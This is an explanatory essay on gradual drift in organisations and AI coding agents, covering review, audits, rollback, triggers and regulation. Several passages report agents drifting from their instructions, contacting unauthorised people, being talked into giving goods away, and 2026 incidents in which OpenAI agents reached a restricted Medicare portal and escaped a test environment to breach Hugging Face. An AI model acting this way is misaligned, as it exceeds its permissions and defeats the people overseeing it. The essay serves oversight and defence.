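Researchers described drift in people's practice long before AI agents existed. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook examined how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. He used the term "practical drift" to describe how local practice slowly departs from written procedure. Each unit had sensibly adapted the rules to its own daily work, but the adaptations failed when the units had to rely on one another.

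Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a related process at NASA, the "normalisation of deviance". Engineers found unexpected damage to seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, but every safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The shuttle completed 24 missions before the Challenger disaster, yet 24 successes are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 12%. A team relies on the same kind of evidence when it stops reading low-risk changes, sees no harm and then stops reading riskier ones.

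### How harmless changes add up

Reviewers usually check a code change by reading its "diff", which shows the lines added or removed. In *Beyond the 'Diff'*, Casserini and colleagues (2026) argue that diffs hide what they call agentic entropy, the growing divergence between what coding agents do and how the designers meant the system to work.

They describe three ways drift can arise. An agent that sees only part of a system may write code that works locally but breaks the overall design. An agent tidying up clumsy old code may remove a delay or a duplicate check that was there for a reason no one remembers. Agents can also overload reviewers, who then understand less and less of the system and find the next divergence harder to notice.

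In their invented example, a web application sends every database request through one dedicated layer. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue. The agent adds a cache of recent answers, but fills it by querying the database directly. The code passes its tests and the catalogue gets faster. The new query looks ordinary, so a reviewer has to know the design to object to it. If the dedicated layer also checks who may see each record, every such shortcut skips that check.

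Casserini and colleagues propose giving agents machine-readable design rules, recording the agents' plans and actions, and showing reviewers where the two conflict. They have not tested this. In their example, an automated rule against database queries outside the dedicated layer would also work, without anyone having to read the agent's reasoning. Such rules help only with the parts of a design that somebody has written down.

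Drift can also build up in quantities that reviewers do measure. Suppose the reviewers of a payment system reject any change that slows it by more than 2%, and every change slows it by 1%. All the changes pass, and after 70 of them payments take twice as long. If the reviewers had compared each version with the original speed and allowed a 10% slowdown, they would have stopped the tenth change.

### The hidden stock of faults

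Harmful changes that escape review stay in the system until somebody finds them. Suppose an organisation makes 2,000 changes a month, 0.5% of them harmful, and review catches 70% of the harmful ones. Review then stops seven of the ten harmful changes each month and misses three. If each missed change takes six months to find, the system contains 18 hidden faults at any time.

Now the volume triples and the catch rate falls to 40%. Of 30 harmful changes a month, review stops 12 and 18 escape. The hidden stock eventually settles at 108, because

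hidden faults = harmful changes per month × share that escape × months to discovery

The stock takes six months to reach that level:

| Month after the increase | Faults that escape | Faults that people find | Hidden faults at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 | 18 | 3 | 33 |
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 63 |
| 6 | 18 | 3 | 108 |
| 7 and later | 18 | 18 | 108 |

For half a year, people still find three faults a month while the number of undiscovered faults grows sixfold. A manager who watches only the incident log would see nothing wrong. The flat reversal rates that He and colleagues found could conceal a similar build-up. In practice, people find some faults sooner than others, so discoveries would rise gradually but still lag behind the growth in undiscovered faults.

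The rates are invented, but the formula shows what would reduce the stock. At the higher volume, either restoring the catch rate to 70% or finding faults in three months instead of six would halve the stock to 54. If people understood the system less well and needed nine months, the stock would rise to 162. In a claims office, some wrong decisions are never found, so part of the stock would keep growing.

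### What happens when agents keep editing the same code

In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 make 60 successive changes to one part of a web application, each adding or revising a business rule. Sagenschneider ran this sequence ten times for each combination of two software frameworks and five sets of working conditions, for a total of 6,000 changes.

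The agent's new rule passed its own tests more than 99% of the time. But in the conventional framework with no extra instructions, only 27% of the versions produced by the last twelve changes passed the tests for every rule so far. A reviewer who checked only whether each new rule worked would have approved nearly all of these changes. Two ambiguous tests make the 27% figure lower than it should be. Sagenschneider is affiliated with the maker of the other framework, but overall correctness also fell sharply in that framework.

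Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, looked for the cause of such problems. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and ran each later task twice, with the agent starting once from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own.

Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work, with a plausible range of 4.1 to 7.2. Two thirds of those starting points already failed an earlier test. When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance. The disadvantage therefore came mainly from unrepaired faults, and a team can find many of them by rerunning every old test after every change.

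Other results are less reassuring about code structure. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by having them repeatedly extend programs they had written themselves, across 36 problems with 196 stages in all. "Structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions, rose in 77% of runs, and redundant or duplicated code increased in 75.5%. One program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages.

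Erosion also rose in 53% of the 473 human-maintained projects that Orlanski and colleagues used for comparison, though in much smaller steps. The comparison is loose because each stage of the test adds a whole feature to a small program, while a human change may alter a few lines in a large one. Telling the agents to avoid clutter made their code cleaner at first but generally did not slow the decline. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so more recent models may do better.

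The two sets of results can both be right. Pan and colleagues followed only three changes in mostly small projects and measured how hard the code was for later agents to work on. An agent may cope with a 240-line function that a person would struggle to repair at night. Neither experiment tested whether people found the code harder to work on, which matters more for oversight than whether agents did.

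One possible reason for the decline is that agents read less of the existing code as work continues. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports that agents read 84% of the relevant existing code in the first round but only 35% in the fifth. When agents were asked to tidy up code in *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), most of the improvement came in the first pass. Later passes added code and made its parts more dependent on one another without further gains in quality.

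Evidence from real projects is mixed. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that after projects began using agents, code complexity rose by 53% in those with the least developed practices for guiding them and by 27% in the others. The projects with better-developed practices may have had other advantages. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests up to July 2025 and found that developers reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human ones. Code from the five agents in the study was also less likely than human code to contain certain security weaknesses. These findings are evidence against the idea that agents' code is generally worse, but they reveal little about the combined effect of many changes.

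### Agents on long tasks

An agent can drift during a single task even if nobody edits the system. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) puts 56 of its 695 failure cases in this category. In one, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers talked it into lowering prices and giving away goods until the business went broke.

Experiments suggest that newer models resist this kind of pressure fairly well, with exceptions. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged them to favour companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, drifted. But when other models took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and could see its history, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the main experiments.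 When one agent hands over to another, it may therefore be safer to pass on the original instructions and the current state of the work than the whole conversation.

Coding agents varied more in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026). Each agent carried out 12 tasks under a standing instruction, while the code contained comments opposing it. In one version, the instruction was to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was disobeying this instruction in all ten runs, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 never disobeyed it. GPT-5 mini's owner might welcome the security checks it added, but the agent was no longer following instructions.

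Checking only final results can miss much of this drift. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent under repeated pressure searched for people outside the authorised group in all 15 runs but contacted any of them in only two. Someone who checked only the messages sent would have found a problem in those two runs. With twice as many pressuring messages, the agent contacted unauthorised people in four runs. When its purpose was vague, it did so in 13 of 15 runs, so clear instructions mattered more than the number of pressuring messages.

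An agent can fail more often on longer tasks without having drifted. If every step carries a constant 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. To check for drift, a team can compare the failure rate per step early and late in a run, since only a rising rate suggests drift.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and began monitoring whole runs as well as single actions before it restored limited access.

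### Knight Capital: old code and unread warnings

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight Capital, a large stock trading firm, describes how years of small changes can combine with one mistake. Knight stopped using a certain trading function in 2003 but left its code in place. In 2005 staff moved the code that signaled to the function that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician by mistake installed new software on only seven of the eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once started the old function.

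On the morning of 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Knight made about four million unwanted trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

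Missing a server was a simple error that a second technician might have caught. It was so expensive because of drift. Unused code had stayed in the system for nine years, someone had changed that code without testing it, and staff had grown used to ignoring messages. A reviewer who looked only at the July change could have approved it without learning any of this.

### Robodebt: a bad rule at scale

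Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was mainly a design error. It compared the fortnightly income that welfare recipients reported with annual figures from the tax office. When people supplied no other evidence, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in half a year and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have had an income while claiming benefits and to owe money. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches and used averaging only in limited circumstances. The new scheme removed most of that human work while the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week, according to a 2017 Senate committee report.

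The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the law. Because the rule itself did not drift, comparing the system with its original design would have shown it working as intended. Such comparisons are not enough, since somebody must also check whether the original design was right. Human checks had limited the harm from the bad rule, and removing them multiplied it. The government eventually agreed to refund or cancel more than A$1.7 billion in debts.

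### OpenAI's disclosures in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI research model gained access to a restricted Australian portal for Medicare statistics. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, and OpenAI notified the responsible agency on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

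The government therefore heard about the breach 84 days after it happened, which Albanese said was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The public learned of the breach about two weeks after the government was notified, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government.

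In July, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the news site CTech. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. By mid-October, the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. OpenAI admitted that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand", CTech reports.

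These accounts do not establish that any agent's aims changed gradually. The agents may have behaved this way from the start, or made isolated errors. The clearest lesson is about how long people took to act. The 84 days may include both the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it took to report it. An organisation should measure these separately, because better monitoring shortens the time to notice, while a firm deadline for telling the affected party shortens the time to report.

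### A fixed baseline

An organisation needs a record of the system as its owners approved it. The baseline should include:

- the system's purpose and the main rules of its design
- its error rate and speed on a set of known cases
- the permissions of every agent
- the versions of the AI model and the software around it
- the steps that people are supposed to carry out

If the owners accept a change in behaviour, they should record a new baseline and keep the old one. Replacing the baseline after every release would recreate the problem of the payment system that slowed by 1% at a time.

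Software versions are on the list because they change often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that developers of the software around coding agents publish 10 to 18 releases a week, many of which install automatically. The study tested 35 successive releases of that software with the same model, which is a good way to separate changes caused by the software from changes caused by the model.

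### Repeated reference tasks

The organisation should then run the same tasks at regular intervals, using whatever version is in operation at the time, and compare the results with the baseline. Since agents' answers vary, it needs to know beforehand how much variation is normal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes running the same task repeatedly with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory.

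An organisation that tests an agent on a small set of tasks can reliably detect only large changes in performance. If the agent's success rate falls from 95% to 90%, the organisation needs about 430 independent results from before the drop and 430 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 results from each period, it would usually miss the drop.

Fixed tasks cannot reveal that the world has changed, because their contents never change. People should therefore also judge a fresh random sample of real cases, and compare the two sets of results:

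| Fixed reference tasks | Fresh real cases | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No drift in anything the tests measure |
| Steady | Worse | The world or the mix of cases has changed |
| Worse | Worse | The system has changed |
| Worse | Steady | The fault affects rare cases, or the reference tasks are out of date |

The people who judge the cases can change too. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants, using 2,611 recordings that reviewers had scored between March and August 2026. When a stricter reviewer joined, the agent's scores seemed to stop improving. Two reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches, so the researchers could correct for the difference in strictness, and they found the agent had kept improving. Complaints about interviews also fell relative to other complaints. An organisation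 can make the same correction if its reviewers overlap, or if they rescore some old cases without knowing which are old.

The agent's reliability also changed between recorded software releases. Zhang and Esposito calculated how quickly an evaluation becomes out of date. If *P* is the uncertainty just after an evaluation (measured as a variance), *q* is the variance that unexplained movement adds each week, and *D* is the size of a change that matters, the evaluation stops being informative after

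(*D*² − *P*) / *q* weeks

For this agent, the best interval between evaluations was about five weeks, though the estimate is imprecise because it rests on a few sudden changes. Other systems will need different intervals. Under the same model, when measurement error is small, an evaluation that costs four times as much should happen half as often.

### Reviewing the whole system

Every few months, someone who did not approve the recent changes should check whether the system still serves its purpose. The reviewer should look for code that nobody uses, exceptions that contradict one another, and alerts that nobody reads. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes agents that carried old permissions into new tasks, so the reviewer should also check whether each permission is still needed.

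Records are a poor guide to drift in people's practice, because staff often fill them in to match the written procedure rather than what they did. The reviewer has to watch people work. If everybody skips a step, the organisation should find out why, then either restore it or change the procedure. Some departures are improvements, but someone should decide deliberately whether to keep them.

Robodebt also raises the question of whether the approved design was lawful and sensible in the first place, which a comparison with the baseline cannot answer. Complaints and successful appeals are useful evidence on this if someone outside the team reads them.

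### Time from fault to discovery

The organisation should record when each serious fault entered the system, when someone noticed it and when someone fixed it. The time between the fault entering the system and someone noticing it is the discovery time in the hidden-stock formula.

A simple average of the time taken to find faults is misleading, because it leaves out faults that nobody has found yet. In a system that is six months old, every known fault took less than six months to find. It is better to group faults by the month they entered the system and count how many were found within one month, three months and a year. Old groups that keep growing are a sign of slow discovery. Testers can also plant harmless faults in the running system and time how long people take to notice them.

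Reid and colleagues point out that programs can check much of the output of software work and that errors surface quickly, whereas in law a qualified practitioner has to judge the work. Errors in contracts or insurance claims will therefore probably take longer to find than a software team's discovery times suggest, and someone may need to recheck a random sample of old decisions to find them at all.

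### Rehearsed rollback

Finding drift helps only if people can return the system to a safe state. At Knight Capital, an attempt to do this under pressure increased the losses. Staff should practise on a copy of the system, including when they do not yet know the cause, and measure how long they take to stop it and how long to restore it. When a system is losing $10 million a minute, a plan that takes half an hour is too slow, so an automatic limit has to stop the system before anyone investigates.

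Restoring old software does not undo payments, emails or decisions already sent or made, so a claims office should also practise finding every customer a faulty rule affected, suspending further action against them and correcting the decisions. If a system has drifted slowly, the previous version may be as bad as the current one, so staff need to know which earlier version was sound and whether it still works with today's data.

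## Setting a budget and acting when oversight falls behind

Few organisations have the staff time to do every check. In the comparison below, the times for reading a change and approving an action are those assumed earlier for the hypothetical team and its agents. The audit times come from the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues have planned, and the rest come from experiments.

| Check | People's time | Delay | What it can detect | Evidence |
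|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a change | 15 minutes per change | Until a reviewer is free | Faults visible in that change | Experiments show that people miss many faults |
| Approving a risky action | 6 minutes per action | The agent waits | A harmful step before it happens | Quick approvals stopped 14% of planted commands in one study and 60% of out-of-scope actions in another |
| Explanation gate | About 2 minutes per encounter | Until the person passes | People who cannot explain what they accept | One experiment, with novices |
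| AI review | 15 minutes per flagged change | Usually short | Some faults, with false alarms | Several tests, with widely varying results |
| Reference tasks | Little, once someone has written the tasks | None | Changes in how the system behaves | Sound statistics, little field experience |
| Practice repair without AI | 30 minutes in the gate experiment | None | People who could not regain control | Researchers have used it to measure understanding, not to maintain it |
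| Comprehension audit | 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per contribution | None unless the team fails | Widespread loss of understanding | No trial yet |

An audit seems slow partly because a contribution is much larger than a pull request. If a contribution contained 200 pull requests, auditing it would take about 16 minutes per pull request, roughly what the hypothetical team needs for ordinary review.

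The checks that test understanding most directly have the least evidence behind them. An organisation that adopts a gate or an audit is therefore running an experiment, and should keep the records needed to judge the result.

### Fifty hours a week

If the hypothetical team also had to approve its agents' 20 riskiest actions each day, it could divide its 50 hours like this:

| Use of time | Amount per week | Hours |
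|---|---|---|
| Reading changes that the AI reviewer flagged | 64 at 15 minutes | 16 |
| Approving the riskiest actions | 100 at 6 minutes | 10 |
| Reading other changes, chosen at random | 36 at 15 minutes | 9 |
| Explaining the most important changes | 30 at 10 minutes | 5 |
| Planted faults, reference tasks and practice repairs | As time allows | 10 |

A busy team will be tempted to cut the random sample and the practice repairs first, because nobody is waiting for the results. But without them the team can't tell what its other checks are missing.

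Nearly 500 of the team's 600 weekly changes would still go out without a second person reading them. At the error rates assumed for the AI reviewer, about 25 of those would be faulty. The budget may be adequate if these faults are minor and easy to reverse. If some could be serious, reallocating the 50 hours won't help enough, and the organisation has to add hours or make fewer changes.

### Audits in a large department and a small one

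The pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,150 hours. If each person works 500 hours a quarter, that equals 2.3% of a quarter's work for a department of 100 people and 11.5% for a department of 20.

The small department spends five times as much time per person on audits because the number of audits depends mainly on the failure rate it wants to detect, not on how many people it employs. It needs slightly fewer audits if its pool of work is small. If it produces 40 contributions a year and four are poorly understood, 17 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four, provided the auditors recognise every failure. Spread over a year, those audits would take about 2.2% of the department's hours, but the department might not learn of a problem for months.

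Staff spend only 150 of the 1,150 hours, or 1.5% of the small department's working time for the quarter. Auditors spend the other 1,000, so a company that hires outsiders mostly spends money, while one that uses its own experts loses the work they would otherwise have done.

### What late discovery costs

The savings from the checks are much harder to estimate. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw that reaches a trained AI model is expensive to fix, because the company has to train the model again. They do not estimate that cost, and nobody can measure the losses that comprehension audits prevent until someone runs them. Knight Capital's losses show how bad a late discovery can be, but they are a poor guide to the average one.

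An organisation can still calculate how much a check would have to save. If an hour of expert time costs $150, the pilot would cost $172,500. It would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $10 million failure by about 1.7 percentage points.

The hidden-stock formula can also be used to set a budget. If each undiscovered fault costs $500 a month in refunds, complaints and extra work, a stock of 108 faults costs $54,000 a month. Finding faults in three months instead of six would eventually save $27,000 a month, enough to pay for 180 hours of checking. These prices are invented, and an organisation would need to replace them with figures from its own incidents, including the staff hours spent on repairs. A claims office will probably underestimate its losses, because it never hears about some of its wrong decisions.

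### Six responses, from mild to severe

When the checks show that oversight is falling behind, the organisation can respond in several ways:

| Response | When it fits | How soon it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow what agents may do | Faults cluster in one kind of work | The same day | People do that work again |
| Cap the rate of change | Reviewers are short of time across the board | The same day | Some of the extra output |
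| Add reviewers | The load will stay high and qualified people are available | Weeks or months | Salaries, and experts' time for training |
| Restore lost understanding | People fail practice repairs or audits | Weeks or months | New work, while people study the system |
| Roll back | A recent version is doing harm and an earlier one was sound | Minutes or hours, if staff have practised | Everything useful in the newer version |
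| Stop | Nobody can limit the harm in another way | Minutes | The whole service |

An organisation doesn't have to try these in order. If an agent is sending thousands of wrong payments, someone should stop it immediately and work out a milder response later. If reviewers are merely rushed, a cap is enough.

The cap should apply to work that needs human review. A limit of 40 changes a week to payment software protects reviewers better than a limit of 300 changes of any kind, which programmers could meet by combining small changes into large ones. Urgent repairs should be exempt, with a record of who declared them urgent.

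New reviewers make the shortage worse at first, because experienced colleagues have to train them. The organisation may therefore also need to cap automated work until the newcomers can work alone. To restore lost understanding, it could assign two people to each important part of the system and delay new features in that part until both can find a fault planted there.

Stopping automation isn't always safe. If a claims office switches off automatic payments, customers go unpaid unless staff can take over, so the office has to keep enough people who regularly decide claims by hand.

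### Fixing the trigger beforehand

People should decide what will trigger each response before they see the measurements. Once a warning appears, managers with a deadline to meet can usually find an innocent explanation. NASA's engineers accepted more and more damage to the shuttle's seals in this way as flights kept returning safely.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measurements of automation, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits. Earlier proposals for pausing AI development depend mostly on what the models can do, such as whether they have dangerous abilities. Bodkin and colleagues found none that depends on whether the people responsible understand their work.

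An invented set of triggers for a software team might look like this:

| Measurement | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Review time for high-risk changes | Median below 10 minutes for two weeks | Cap high-risk changes |
| Planted faults in approval requests | Reviewers catch fewer than 10 of 20 in a month | Rotate reviewers and reduce their load |
| Practice repair of a critical system | Nobody on duty finds the fault within an hour | Hold new features until the team passes |
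| Harmful action in the running system | A single case | Stop the agent |

Any threshold will sometimes give the wrong result. Reviewers who catch 70% of planted faults on average would set off the second trigger in fewer than 2% of months, but that is almost a one-in-five chance of a false alarm over a year. Reviewers who catch only 40% would set it off in about three months out of four. Because the measurement is noisy, the response should cause little disruption and be easy to reverse. Stopping a whole service should require stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is so great that waiting for that evidence would be reckless.

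A more basic objection is that a fixed threshold can miss the danger it was meant to capture. Bodkin and colleagues cite Field, Douglas and Krueger's survey of 25 AI researchers, in which researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for automated AI research. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. A claims office would face the same problem if it required staff to spend at least ten minutes on each file and they left files open while doing something else.

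Combining measurements helps with this. Chan and colleagues argue that no single measure is adequate, and that it could be a serious warning if defects rise while AI is used more for high-stakes decisions. They rank the easiest ways for AI companies to track oversight as recording where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and what agents have permission to do. They rank tracing defects back through the reviews that missed them as the most work. A small organisation could start with the three easy records and add defect tracing for its most serious failures.

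### Who can stop the system

Whoever is on duty when a system starts doing harm needs the authority to stop it without asking a manager. They also need a working switch and enough understanding to know when to use it. Finally, they need an assurance that an honest false alarm won't count against them, because if one person is reprimanded for an unnecessary shutdown, the next will hesitate.

Restarting should be harder than stopping. Before a restart, someone who doesn't benefit from the release should confirm that the problem is fixed and that the people responsible can explain it. A manager may have good reasons to override a trigger, but the override should carry the manager's name, a written reason and an expiry date.

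Bodkin and colleagues propose that the heads of engineering and research enforce the limits and that the auditors monitor whether they do. These heads are also responsible for release dates, so it would be safer to report every override to someone outside their departments, such as a board member. In a small firm, that person might be the owner or a trusted client.

### Does slowing down cost more than it saves?

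Managers may object that slowing down sacrifices more than any other response. If agents triple a team's output, returning to the old rate appears to give up two thirds of it, and He and colleagues saw no sudden drop in quality as output rose.

The loss is smaller if much of the extra output never becomes anything useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. On these figures, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before, and somebody may have to review the extra work.

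If the same ratio held for the hypothetical team, growing from 200 to 600 changes a week (a 200% rise) would yield about a third more finished results. Going back to 200 would then cut changes by two thirds but finished results by only about a quarter.

This estimate is rough because a release can contain more or better features than it used to, and download counts exclude companies' internal tools. A cap might also hold back the most valuable changes rather than average ones. The 180% figure is the top of a range, so the ratio could be less extreme in many workplaces.

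How much a team loses by slowing down also depends on why releases lag behind coding. If finished changes are already waiting for review, the team loses almost nothing by producing fewer, because the extra ones would only have joined the queue. Adding reviewers would then help more than adding agents. If the delay comes later, for example because customers can absorb only so many new features, extra reviewers won't increase useful output, although they may still prevent harm.

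Slowing down is therefore worthwhile for work that has a long queue and whose faults are serious and slow to surface. It probably isn't worthwhile for work that is easy to test and reverse. A claims office has another reason to be careful about slowing down, because each delayed decision leaves a customer waiting for money, whereas few people suffer if a new software feature arrives a month late.

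### What the rules require in December 2026

The main rules and commitments on AI oversight leave organisations to set most of these limits themselves. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article does not clearly specify how much those people must understand. The EU has also delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including this one, until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

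Many agents may never fall under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The same underlying model could be high-risk in a school but not in a software team, so a company should check each intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. They also argue that the Act's approach to oversight does not suit systems designed to work largely without people.

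US banks have long had supervisory guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a faulty or misused model. Good practice includes documenting each model and logging and fixing problems that arise in use. Regulators revised the guidance in 2026, but a passage quoted by Bodkin and colleagues calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both from the guidance. Banks can still apply the same practices to their AI agents.

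In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

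None of these measures requires a test of whether people understand the work they oversee. Article 14 comes closest, but it concerns whether a system's design makes understanding possible, and someone could fail to understand a well-designed system. The commitments Stan lists do not mention staff understanding. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that its audits check whether management processes exist, not what staff know.

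The new auditors could include such tests if the companies agreed. Until then, an organisation that wants to know whether its people understand their work has to find out for itself.

### A wait before a stronger model builds the next

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published that November, outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a speed limit on using AI to build better AI.

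Under the speed limit, a company that trained a leading model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future leading models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, along with a pause and an international agreement. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and its model gives a rough idea of what each measure would achieve:

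| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement | About two months |
| Wait of 14 days | About two weeks |
| Starting one large training run six weeks late | Two to three days |

These are median projections with wide uncertainty, and they assume companies keep to the waits throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström dismisses the 14 days as inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

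David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, objects to the plan for the opposite reason. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that the plan would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

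The objection is strong against compulsory audits and risk assessments, because the same 22 audits from the pilot take five times as large a share of staff time in a 20-person department as in a 100-person one. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to models that significantly advance the frontier. A start-up that adapts an existing model for insurers would not have to wait. Much would depend on how the law defined a significant advance, and large companies would probably have the most influence over that definition.

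In September Sacks had already told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they were worried. He prefers to rely on product liability and market pressure instead of an approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The EU plans to treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, so a maker can owe compensation for a defect even if the maker was not careless.

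Liability gives every company a reason to find faults early and leaves it free to choose the cheapest check. But it applies only after someone has suffered harm and traced it to the product, so it is least effective against hidden faults and disasters too large for any company to pay for. A company that voluntarily slows down alone may lose ground to rivals that don't, so Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply.

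A waiting period gives people time to catch up but doesn't ensure they use it to understand their own systems. Ninety days would be just about long enough for the planned pilot of comprehension audits. Organisations that use AI but don't develop it could apply the idea on a smaller scale. For example, a claims office could run each new model on its reference tasks for two weeks and have staff compare the results with the old model's before the new model decides any real claims.
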